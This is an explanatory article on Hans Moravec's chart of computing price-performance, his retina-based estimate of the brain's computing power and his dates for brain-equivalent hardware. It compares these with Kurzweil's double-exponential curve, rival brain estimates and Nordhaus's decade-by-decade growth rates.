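# Moravec's chart of computing power per $1,000 and its date for brain-equivalent hardware

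## What does Moravec's chart show, and how was it made?

Moravec's chart of computing power shows how much calculation a fixed sum of money has bought since about 1900. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published it in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and revised it in 1998. He wanted to estimate roughly when a cheap computer would match the processing power of the human brain if the trend continued. By 1998 he put that power at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil later drew on the same data for his own charts.

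The 1998 version has about 150 points, one per machine, from 1900 to 1997. The horizontal axis shows the machine's year, and the vertical axis shows its price-performance, measured as the MIPS that $1,000 bought. A $50,000 computer running at 5 MIPS is therefore plotted at 0.1. Dividing speed by price keeps giant government machines from ranking higher on speed alone. A supercomputer that is 100 times as fast as a small machine and 100 times as expensive appears at the same height.

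The vertical axis is logarithmic, so equal distances upward represent equal multiplications. Each major division is a factor of a thousand. On a linear axis, everything before about 1990 would lie flat along the bottom. On a logarithmic axis, a quantity with a constant doubling time forms a straight line. Ten doublings come to 1,024, so growing a thousandfold in twenty years means doubling about every two years. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the line bends upward. Moravec saw such a bend in his points and titled the figure, on page 60 of his book *Robot*, *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998).

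### Instructions, operations and dollars

An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Most of the machines on the chart predate the MIPS, which came into general use only in the 1980s, according to The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016). *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2007), describes a convention that sets one MIPS as the speed of the VAX 11/780, a minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation. A 1988 industry note on the Tech Insider site applies the unit loosely, using "20-mips" for a machine 15 to 25 times as fast as the VAX on whole-number work.

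Processor designs also differ in how much work a single instruction does. Anders Sandberg raised this objection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), but conceded that no better measure existed and that the flaw matters less when the estimates are only accurate to an order of magnitude (a factor of ten). That seems right for a chart that covers so many orders of magnitude, but it is less reassuring when the question is whether the doubling time is twelve months or eighteen.

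Makers of graphics and AI chips usually rate them in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which measures arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts. MIPS also counts instructions for fetching, comparing and jumping. There is no fixed conversion between the two units, which makes it harder to extend Moravec's curve to modern chips.

The dollar also loses value over time. Economists correct for this by using constant dollars, which express every price in the money of one stated year. Moravec's 1998 caption has "$1000 of computer" and no base year. US consumer prices rose roughly twentyfold between 1900 and 1997, so adjusting for inflation could shift the oldest points by a little over one order of magnitude, on a chart that spans about thirteen by Moravec's own growth rates.

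### From transistor prices to MIPS per $1,000

Moravec drew his first price chart, which tracked transistors, in 1974 to see how soon a faster computer might arrive. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he was doing simple stereoscopic vision on a mainframe in the early 1970s and found the machine hopelessly slow. A version of the chart appears in his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). It runs from a $100 transistor in 1951 to a $1 transistor in 1960, an eight-cent transistor inside an integrated circuit in 1965, and a $5 pocket calculator in 1976, which works out to a twentieth of a cent per transistor. He summarized the trend as a tenfold fall every five years, counting gains in speed and reliability, which is a halving about every 18 months. He also noticed that prices could drop a hundredfold in five years when a mass market opened,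 as it had for transistor radios.

In the same essay, Moravec made his first attempt to measure a whole machine, using an idea from information theory. On this view, a device computes a lot if its next state is hard to predict. If it can move to any of N equally likely states in t seconds, its "compute power" is log2(N)/t bits per second, where log2(N) is the number of yes-or-no choices needed to single out one state from N. A display that flashes 1, 2, 3, 4 at fixed intervals scores close to zero for a viewer who recognizes the pattern and can predict the next number.

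Moravec did the calculation for the PDP-10, a computer made by Digital that most AI laboratories used. It could execute one of 2^5 instructions in about a microsecond, using one of 2^4 accumulators (fast working registers) and one of 2^18 memory locations. That makes 5 + 4 + 18 = 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. Different instruction sequences often end in the same result, so he reduced the figure to about 8.5 million.

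The essay reached a wider public in the science-fiction magazine *Analog* in February 1979. In his 1995 column *Robots Around Us*, the engineer Hal Hardenbergh treats *Mind Children* as an update and expansion of that article. By then Moravec had dropped the transistor as his measure and was plotting the cost of computation, and he wanted to date the arrival of a $10,000 computer. John McCarthy, his former adviser at Stanford, called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate" in 1986 notes on the manuscript, which survive as SAILDART's *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*.

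Moravec revised the chart in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), a paper he submitted in December 1997, and in *Robot*, which has the same figure and nearly the same caption. The target was now a $1,000 personal computer, and the unit was MIPS instead of the bits per second used in *Mind Children*. The data extended to 1997, and students in Richard Wallace's 1994 computer architecture class at New York University had supplied the points for 1987 to 1994. Moravec also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold.

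### One scale for clerks and microprocessors

To put machines of very different kinds on one axis, Moravec turned the idea from his essay into a formula. Nordhaus, who traces it to *Mind Children* and its appendix, prints it like this:

power = [6 + log2(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × add time + multiply time)/8]

The numerator is the information in one operation, in bits. Picking one memory location out of 65,536 takes 16 yes-or-no choices, hence log2(memory). Moravec assumed 32 possible instructions, and choosing among them takes five bits, which presumably accounts for most of the constant 6. The sum also includes half the length of a word, the string of binary digits that the machine handles as a unit. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication.

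Take an invented machine with log2(memory) = 16, 32-bit words, an add time of 1 microsecond and a multiply time of 8 microseconds:

- Information per operation: 6 + 16 + 32/2 = 38 bits
- Average time: (7 × 1 + 8)/8 = 1.875 microseconds
- Power: 38/1.875 ≈ 20 bits per microsecond, or about 20 million bits per second

Halving both times doubles the result. Multiplying the memory by a thousand adds only ten bits to the numerator, an increase of about a quarter. The formula therefore mostly measures arithmetic speed, though a larger memory raises the result modestly. The invented machine performs about 0.53 million average operations a second, or roughly half a MIPS. With words and memory of that size, one MIPS corresponds to 38 million bits per second.

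The formula also works for a person calculating by hand, who has an add time and a multiply time too. Nordhaus's baseline is a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. If that person uses words of five decimal digits (about 17 bits) and has a memory of one number, the formula gives just under one bit per second. Many early machines could not multiply, so Nordhaus assumes that their operators did it by repeated addition. On his scale, the VAX is about 150 million times as powerful as hand calculation.

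For recent machines, Moravec explained in the peer commentary, he instead took his MIPS figures from benchmark suites, which are standard sets of test programs. He counted one point on the SPEC92 suite as 1 MIPS, one on SPEC95 as 40 and one on MacBench as 0.66, and he found that the suites usually agreed to better than a factor of two. Early devices such as adding machines can't run these programs, so the two ends of the curve necessarily rest on different kinds of evidence.

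The data at the left-hand end of the chart are much less reliable. Nordhaus found published estimates for early machines that differed by as much as a factor of three, and he warns of "large errors" in everything before 1945. He had performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the data reasonably reliable for 12 of them. Part of the problem is that speed depends so much on the operator. In a contest in Tokyo in 1946, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan. Nordhaus estimates that the champion was about four and a half times as fast as hand calculation, while someone with the lowest Japanese abacus licence would be 10 percent faster.

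Moravec and Nordhaus also disagree about the period as a whole. Moravec says that by 1940 calculators were a thousand times as fast as manual methods, while Nordhaus says the best pre-war machines were ten to a hundred times as fast. Their agreement elsewhere is weaker evidence than it looks, because according to the research group AI Impacts, an earlier version of Nordhaus's study, from 2001, took much of its data from Moravec's *Mind Children*.

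The formula has no term for input and output, so a computer that is often idle while waiting for punched cards scores as well as one that never waits. Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation had included input-output time in his index in 1966. The formula also leaves out software, although a good compiler or operating system makes a machine more useful without changing its add time.

The formula is hard to apply to parallel machines because it takes only one add time and one multiply time. Multiplying the result by the number of processors would overstate the power of a machine whose processors often wait for one another. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of adapting a robot-mapping program to a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS of effective work from it, compared with 20 MIPS from the workstation on his desk.

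The chart also leaves out running costs, since it divides speed by the cost of the machine alone. Most users of early computers rented their time, so Knight's figures record how many seconds of computing a dollar would rent. Nordhaus includes operating costs in his series because they were substantial for many machines. For a desk calculator, they included the operator's wages. A 1909 Burroughs booklet gives a clerk's wage as $8 a week, or about $400 a year, which is not part of the adding machine's price.

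### The data and Moravec's reading of them

Moravec put the data for the 1998 chart online in a file linked from *Power and Presence* (1998), his web preview of the chapter in *Robot*. Kurzweil's *Exponential Growth of Computing* lists the file among its sources. Readers can also calculate a few points by hand from the prices and speeds in Moravec's prose. The figures below are all round numbers. The PDP-10's price comes from the 1978 essay, and the rest come from the 1997 paper.

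| Machine | Period | Price | Speed | MIPS per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-10 (KA model) | late 1960s | $500,000 | just under 1 MIPS | about 0.002 |
| VAX | early 1980s | $100,000 | 1 MIPS | 0.01 |
| Sun-3 workstation | mid-1980s | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS | 0.1 |
| Low-end personal computer | 1990 | $1,000 | 1 MIPS | 1 |

Computing power per dollar rose a hundredfold from the VAX to the personal computer in eight to ten years, a doubling every 14 to 18 months. From the PDP-10 to the VAX, it rose only fivefold in about 13 years. US prices rose more than two and a half times over those 13 years, so the gain in constant dollars is nearer thirteenfold, still far short of the roughly ninetyfold that a doubling every two years would have given. Four machines are too few to establish a trend, because computers of the same year differed widely in computing power per dollar. The scatter on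 the chart is large until the 1990s, when it narrows. Moravec attributed the narrowing to competition, which drove poor performers off the market faster, but a narrower choice of machines in the sample would have the same effect on the chart.

According to Moravec, mechanical and electromechanical calculators increased the computing available at a given cost a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling it every four years. From 1940 to 1980 it rose a millionfold, doubling every two years, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. He said the doubling time then fell to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. He attributed the faster doubling to microcomputers reaching the consumer market, which made the industry more competitive, and to engineers designing new computers on cheap workstations. The time needed to bring a new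 generation to market fell from two years at the start of the 1980s to under nine months.

These round numbers do not always fit together. According to the description on LibraryThing's page for the 1988 book *Mind Children*, computational power has grown a trillionfold since the end of the nineteenth century. The steps in the 1998 caption multiply to a billionfold increase by 1980. Eight more years at 18 months per doubling would multiply that by about forty, which is still more than an order of magnitude short of a trillion. Different treatment of inflation might explain much of the gap, or the description may refer to raw speed.

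The 12-month doubling time is the newest figure and is based on the fewest years. In the 1997 paper, Moravec wrote only that performance "seems to be" doubling that fast, though *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) applied the rate to the whole of the 1990s. In his web preview, he writes that personal computers provided 10 MIPS in 1993 and over 100 in 1997, which is a doubling about every 14 months if the price stayed constant.

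## How did Moravec get from the curve to a date for brain-equivalent hardware?

Moravec worked out how much computing power it takes to do the job of the retina, a small part of the nervous system, and scaled that figure up to the whole brain. He then picked a price and followed the trend to the date when that price would buy that much computing power.

### From the retina to 100 million MIPS

The retina is a paper-thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its cells compare neighboring patches of light, and each of the million fibers in the optic nerve carries a signal about edges or movement in one patch. In his 1998 paper, Moravec put the output at a million detections about ten times a second. He knew from robot vision that a program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. The rest is multiplication:

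- One image: 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions
- Ten images a second: 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS
- A brain 100,000 times as large as the retina: 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

The inputs are rough. The paper describes a retina less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick, which implies only that the 1,500-cubic-centimeter brain is at least 30,000 times as large. In a later *Scientific American* article, *Rise of the Robots* (2008), Moravec counted only the tenth-of-a-millimeter layer that processes images, which weighs 0.02 grams. This gave a ratio of 75,000, which he rounded up. In *Robots, After All* (2003), he raised the number of instructions per detection to "a few hundred" and called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation".

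100 million MIPS works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec thought that was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He was instead thinking of efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of groups of about a thousand neurons.

His 1988 figure for the brain was ten times lower, although he used the same estimate for the retina. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, repeated the 1988 estimates of a billion computations per second for the retina and ten trillion for the brain. He recalled in 2004 that he had first scaled up by neuron count and later switched to volume, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. But the neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, give a ratio of 1,000, and so only one trillion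 computations per second for the brain. Ten trillion needs a ratio of 10,000, so in 1988 he either used other counts or compromised between count and volume.

In the peer commentary on the 1998 paper, Anders Sandberg argued for counting neurons and concluded that Moravec's total might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But his own figures imply that the total is too large, because a brain with only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina would need 1 to 10 million MIPS. Moravec answered that evolution can as easily build two small neurons as one twice the size, using the same amount of tissue and energy, so it should maximize computing per unit of volume. This is a reasonable guess, but he had no measurement to support it.

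Sandberg also doubted that the retina can stand in for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The retina is flat and repetitive, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may pack in far more computing. Moravec agreed that the retina is not typical but said the error could go either way. Vision matters so much, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have made it unusually efficient. Or the rest of the brain may have evolved better designs because it doesn't need to be transparent. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he added that neurons elsewhere seem to work about as "diligently" as those in the visual system.

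Another commentator, Paul Hughes, suspected that microtubules, tiny structures inside neurons, also compute, which would raise the total at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had started from what the retina accomplishes, so his figure already covers whatever mechanisms the retina uses. That reply works for the retina, but it doesn't rule out a mechanism that matters in the cortex and hardly at all in the eye.

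### Deep Blue and the megabyte

One of Moravec's two checks on his brain estimate used Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers spent about 16,000 instructions on each position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to keep up, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, and he took the near-even match as support for the estimate.

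But nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov used his brain for chess. If the brain were worth 10 million MIPS, his efficiency would have to be about a third, and if it were worth a billion, about one three-hundredth. Either figure would have sounded just as plausible. Kasparov also didn't examine 200 million positions a second, as Deep Blue did, so their similar results are poor evidence that they did similar amounts of computation.

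The other check compares memory with speed. Moravec observed that computers tend to have about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, enough to run through their memory in about a second. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which at that ratio matches the estimate of 100 million MIPS.

The match is less impressive than it looks because the ratio of memory to speed varies so much. By Moravec's own figures, early Macintosh computers all ran at 0.5 MIPS while their memory grew from 0.125 to 4 megabytes, so the ratio ranged from 0.25 to 8 megabytes per MIPS. Applied to the brain, that range allows anything from about 12 million to 400 million MIPS, and even the 1988 estimate falls just outside it. Moravec also attributed the ratio to people using computers at human speeds, and noted that video processors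 and time-lapse cameras have very different ratios.

### The price and the dates

Moravec chose $1,000 because he expected humanlike machines to make economic sense only when they cost less than people. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power, but he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine for work any person can do. In *Robots, After All*, he compared hourly costs, writing that a mobile robot's computer might replace a $10-an-hour driver, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour.

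David Villa, another commentator, thought $20 million was a fair price for proving that machine intelligence is possible, especially if the machine could then help design cheaper successors. Moravec replied that the project would cost hundreds of millions and that no sponsor saw the need. He added that computing power increases only in proportion to the money spent, while waiting multiplies the power that money can buy.

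Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, made a stronger objection to the $1,000 price. A $1,000 human-level machine that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, hundreds of times less than its work is worth. Grace expected someone to build one once the hardware cost about $1 million. Raising the price a thousandfold brings the date forward by ten doublings, which is ten years if computing power per dollar doubles every year and fifteen if it doubles every 18 months.

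In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. He later remembered the forecast differently. In the preface to *Robot* (Moravec, 1998, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*), he described it as humanlike performance in $10,000 personal computers in forty years. In 2004 he recalled a $10,000 machine by about 2020 or 2030.

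| Year of forecast | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 |
| 1988 | $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 |
| 1998 (paper) | home computer, about $1,000 | before 2030 |
| 1998 (preface) | $1,000 computer with humanlike competence | about 2038 |
| 2000 | personal computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 2003 | personal computer | 2023 to 2033 |
| 2008 | personal computer | 2028 to 2038 |

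In the last three rows, Moravec makes the same forecast of twenty or thirty more years. The gap he wanted to close shrank from a millionfold to a hundred-thousandfold to ten-thousandfold, so the pace he needed slowed from a doubling every 12 to 18 months in 2000 to one every 18 to 27 months in 2008. Grace dates the last forecast to 2009, when it appeared online, and suggests that Moravec lengthened it because cost reductions had abated. Moravec did write that they had, but in context he meant that the price of a whole machine had stopped falling and that buyers were getting more speed instead. In the same article, he predicted a robot with human intellectual abilities in 2040.

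### Twenty doublings

A reader can redo the extrapolation from a personal computer of 1997, which ran at roughly 100 MIPS. Reaching the brain estimate of 100 million MIPS takes a millionfold gain, or about 20 doublings (2^20 is 1,048,576). If that computer cost $1,000, the date depends only on the doubling time. The last column shows how far a tenfold error in the brain estimate, about 3.3 doublings, would move the date.

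| Doubling time | Date reached | Shift from a tenfold error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2017 | 3.3 years |
| 18 months | 2027 | 5 years |
| 24 months | 2037 | 6.6 years |

Moravec wrote that computer performance seemed to be doubling every 12 months, which implies brain-equivalent hardware in 2017, but in his paper he gave the date as "before 2030". He came closer to 2017 in the peer commentary, where he sketched a model that starts from 100 MIPS, halves the cost of computing every year and reaches human-level AI in year 20. He also wrote there of "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

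His data favor the later date. Moravec's speeds for personal computers from 1993 to 1997 gave a doubling time of about 14 months, and at that pace the 20 doublings end in about 2021. The evidence for an even faster rate is that machines in AI laboratories went from 1 MIPS in 1990 to 500 in 1998, or nine doublings in eight years. But those figures don't measure price-performance, because they cover the machines researchers had, whatever they cost. Reaching the target by 2030 required computing per dollar to double only about every 20 months, so Moravec had left room for a considerable slowdown, even though he thought progress might speed up.

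### Rival estimates, in years

Because computing power grows exponentially, even large disagreements about how much the brain has change the date only moderately. In the peer commentary, Sandberg estimated the brain's computing power from the cortex's columns, which are clusters of about 100 neurons. He assumed 10^8 columns, each connected to 1 percent of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 signals per second on each link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. If computing power doubles every 18 months, reaching that level takes ten more years. Moravec thought this method was a poor way to measure computation, since very different amounts of switching can produce the same result.

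Ten years later Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the cost of emulating a brain, or copying its workings in software. Grace reports that participants in their workshop considered three levels of detail most plausible, and that these require 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s. She converts Moravec's 100 million MIPS to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, using a relation that Sandberg and Bostrom fitted to real computers. The lowest figure is 15 doublings above Moravec's and the highest is 38. At 18 months per doubling, the date moves from 2027 to about 2050 for the lowest figure and about 2084 for the highest. These higher figures don't refute Moravec's, because emulation reproduces the brain's machinery and his estimate was for a program that only has to do the same job.

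*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith's report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compares four methods of estimating that power. One of them, like Moravec's, scales up from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 percent. The 10^15 figure is about 30 times Moravec's on Grace's conversion, which would push his date back seven or eight years at 18 months per doubling.

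All these delays would be longer if prices stopped falling quickly. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) estimates that MIPS per dollar has grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s. A later update to that page, using data from around 2011 to 2017, reports that the cheapest hardware was taking 10 to 16 years to improve tenfold in FLOP/s per dollar. At that rate, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would shift the date by more than a decade.

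### Does affordable hardware set the pace of AI?

Moravec also argued that AI improves at the pace its researchers get faster computers, so capable machines should follow soon after cheap computing power. John McCarthy had already rejected an early version of this argument in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He thought the computers of 1976 might be enough with good programs, but allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

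Moravec's main evidence was that the typical AI program still had only about 1 MIPS to run on from 1960 to 1990, while general computer power, he wrote, grew a hundred-thousandfold. Budgets had shrunk as fast as computing got cheaper. By his account, AI researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Once machines could get no cheaper, they got faster instead. Programs began to read text and recognize speech, and robots that could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s drove across the country in the 1990s.

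Computer chess serves as a comparison group. As Moravec (1998) pointed out in *The big freeze*, manufacturers lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily throughout the stall.

The economist Robin Hanson was not persuaded. In the peer commentary, he noted that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because these fields looked limited by computing power. They worked instead on problems that seemed limited by knowledge, where faster machines might change little. Hanson also argued that if computing power sets the pace, a funder should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in such extreme cases and that ten people could not do enough trial and error, but he held to his view for ordinary conditions.

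Work in Moravec's own laboratory is a counterexample. He recounts in the *Scientific American* article that in 1992 his group found ways to cut the computation needed for three-dimensional robot maps a hundredfold. At one doubling a year, hardware would have taken almost seven years to give the same gain.

Later evidence is mixed too. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) attributed 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The two findings are compatible because they cover different tasks and years. Kaplan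 still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. One reason may be that researchers need it to run experiments that test new algorithms. That would support a weaker form of Moravec's claim, in which hardware speeds up the search for good programs but doesn't determine when researchers find them.

Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations a second, covers running a finished mind but not creating it. He expected factories to train robot programs on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own and then copy the results. According to Kaplan, Anthropic used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Performing 10^26 operations would take about 30,000 years at 10^14 a second, and about 30 years on a computer 1,000 times as fast. A cheap brain-equivalent computer may therefore be able to run a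 capable program long before anyone could train one on it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the brain's total computation is almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted AI's arrival by asking when engineers would be able to supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky also portrayed Moravec as having forecast human-level AI for about 2010. In 1988, Moravec had given that date for brain-equivalent hardware in a $10 million supercomputer, and he expected humanlike machines some two decades after that.

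The comparison with watts is fair to estimates that count neurons or signals, but less fair to the retina calculation, in which Moravec compared a piece of tissue with working programs that do roughly the same job. His conversion rate is therefore based on a measurement, but only for detecting edges and motion. For the rest of the brain, he had to assume that programmers would find equally efficient programs soon after the hardware became cheap. When the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch pressed him on this, Moravec asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only 1,000 times smaller than ours, and by his reckoning AI researchers had worked for decades with computers a hundred million times too weak. This is a good explanation of why AI had disappointed by 1990, but it doesn't establish when AI would succeed once the hardware existed.

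## Did computing power per dollar really grow faster than exponentially, as Moravec and Kurzweil said?

Growth in computing power per dollar did speed up during the twentieth century, but mostly in two jumps, around 1945 and 1985, and it seems to have slowed in between. Moravec, and later Ray Kurzweil, saw a single curve that steepened throughout.

### Kurzweil's version of the chart

Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) has two charts of calculations per second per $1,000. *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* covers the twentieth century, and *Exponential Growth of Computing* continues to 2100. Both charts list *Mind Children* and Moravec's data file among their sources, along with museum pages, magazine articles and histories of computing. On the second chart, Kurzweil added horizontal lines for the computing power of one insect brain, one mouse brain, one human brain and all human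 brains combined, to show when $1,000 is supposed to buy that much.

Kurzweil had already made the argument in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which plotted 49 "famous" calculators and computers in constant dollars and sorted them into five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, when the next technology takes over. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only integrated circuits. He put the doubling time for computing power per dollar at three years from 1910 to 1950, two years from 1950 to 1966, and one year by 2001.

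The essay includes a formula fitted to the twentieth-century data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This gives 10^−5 for 1900 and 10^9.4 for 2000, a gain of 14.4 orders of magnitude. About five of them come before 1950 and more than nine after, whereas steady exponential growth would add 7.2 in each half-century. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. Kurzweil calls this a double exponential because the rate of growth is growing exponentially.

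*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book, derives faster-than-exponential growth from a simple model. It assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, which together give ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, and makes knowledge accumulate in proportion to computing power multiplied by spending, which gives a double exponential. The faster growth therefore comes entirely from the spending, and it lasts only as long as spending keeps growing exponentially and each extra dollar speeds up discovery as much as the last. Kurzweil also considers variants in which knowledge becomes infinite on a finite date, but he rejects them because matter and energy are finite and because the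 historical trends fit a double exponential, so his case for that shape rests largely on the data.

Kurzweil got his dates by finding when the curve would reach his estimate of the brain's computing power. In a 2001 essay, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected personal computers to reach that level around 2020, in line with his forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), though in the essay's list of dates, $1,000 buys that much around 2023. In the 2005 appendix, he lowered the estimate to 10^16 and kept the date.

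| Computing power (2005 appendix) | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain (10^16 per second) | $1,000 | about 2023 |
| One human brain | one cent | about 2037 |
| All human brains (10^26 per second) | $1,000 | about 2049 |

The curve is so steep that halving the estimate moves the date by less than a year. Even his figure for simulating every neuron and connection in detail, 10^19, adds only about nine years. The dates depend much more on Kurzweil's assumption that the simple calculations neural networks use are at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. Kurzweil (2001) says his figures from 2000 onward are for these simple calculations. He estimated that this brought the dates forward by about six years, so without it the 2023 date becomes roughly 2029. The main text of the 2005 book is also more cautious than its appendix. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity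 is Near*, the main text predicts that $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, while the formula gives 2026.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil describes growth from 1939 to 2023 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart, which means exponential growth rather than the faster kind he had claimed earlier. Computing power per dollar doubled about every 16 months. The new chart starts just as fast growth was beginning, so it leaves out the flat decades that give the longer curve much of its bend. Kurzweil reports that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, while his old formula gives a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. On his own numbers, the double exponential overshot by a factor of about 20 in 18 years. He kept his forecasts of human-level AI by 2029 and a "Singularity", when people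 merge with AI, around 2045.

### Plotting only the best machines

The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson has kept updating Kurzweil's chart, most recently adding AI chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 and Tesla's Dojo. In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), he describes each dot as an attempt to build the best computer with the tools of the day. His later versions show only the machines at the frontier, and he acknowledges that thousands of others lie below it.

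Choosing machines this way affects the shape of the curve. A record can only rise, so a bad decade appears as a gap between dots, never as a dip. The number of machines to choose from also grew enormously, and the best machine tends to be further above average in a large group than in a small one. If the machines of any year are spread around their average with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the best of ten will typically be about six times better than average, and the best of a thousand about forty times better. Growth from ten machines to a thousand would then raise the record by an extra factor of seven, even if the typical machine improved at a constant rate. That is small next to a gain of 14 orders of magnitude, but it bends the curve upward. Picking "famous" machines adds another problem, since a machine can be famous for its speed, its size or its part in a war,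 whatever it cost.

Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, could not find the sources for a later Kurzweil chart that runs to 2010, or tell whether he had adjusted it for inflation. So they built their own series, which showed computing per dollar still growing exponentially. They also point out that Kurzweil uses "exponential" loosely.

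### Decade by decade

Nordhaus tested the shape of the growth curve with ordinary machines as well as record-setting ones. His regression, with 235 observations, fits a line to the logarithm of the cost of computing power in 2006 dollars and lets the line bend in 1945 and every ten years after that. He reports logarithmic rates, so the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) divided by the rate. For 1945 to 1955, the rate is 0.451 per year, which gives a doubling time of about 1.5 years.

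| Period | Fall in cost per year (logarithmic) | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | no clear trend |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

The pre-war rate has a standard error of 1 percentage point, so it could easily be zero. When Nordhaus estimated the date of the break from the data, 1944 fit best, though neighboring years fit almost as well. One of the two big accelerations in his data begins during the Second World War, although Jurvetson wrote that the Great Depression and the world wars made no meaningful difference to the long-term trend.

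The doubling time lengthened for three decades after 1955 and then fell by more than two-thirds, whereas smoothly accelerating growth would have shortened it from each period to the next. Only the changes in growth rate at 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear, and the slowdown at 1975 is borderline. Nordhaus places the slow period in the 1970s, although the regression puts it between 1975 and 1985, and he leaves its cause open. The slow period overlaps with the poor progress between the PDP-10 and the VAX in Moravec's own prices.

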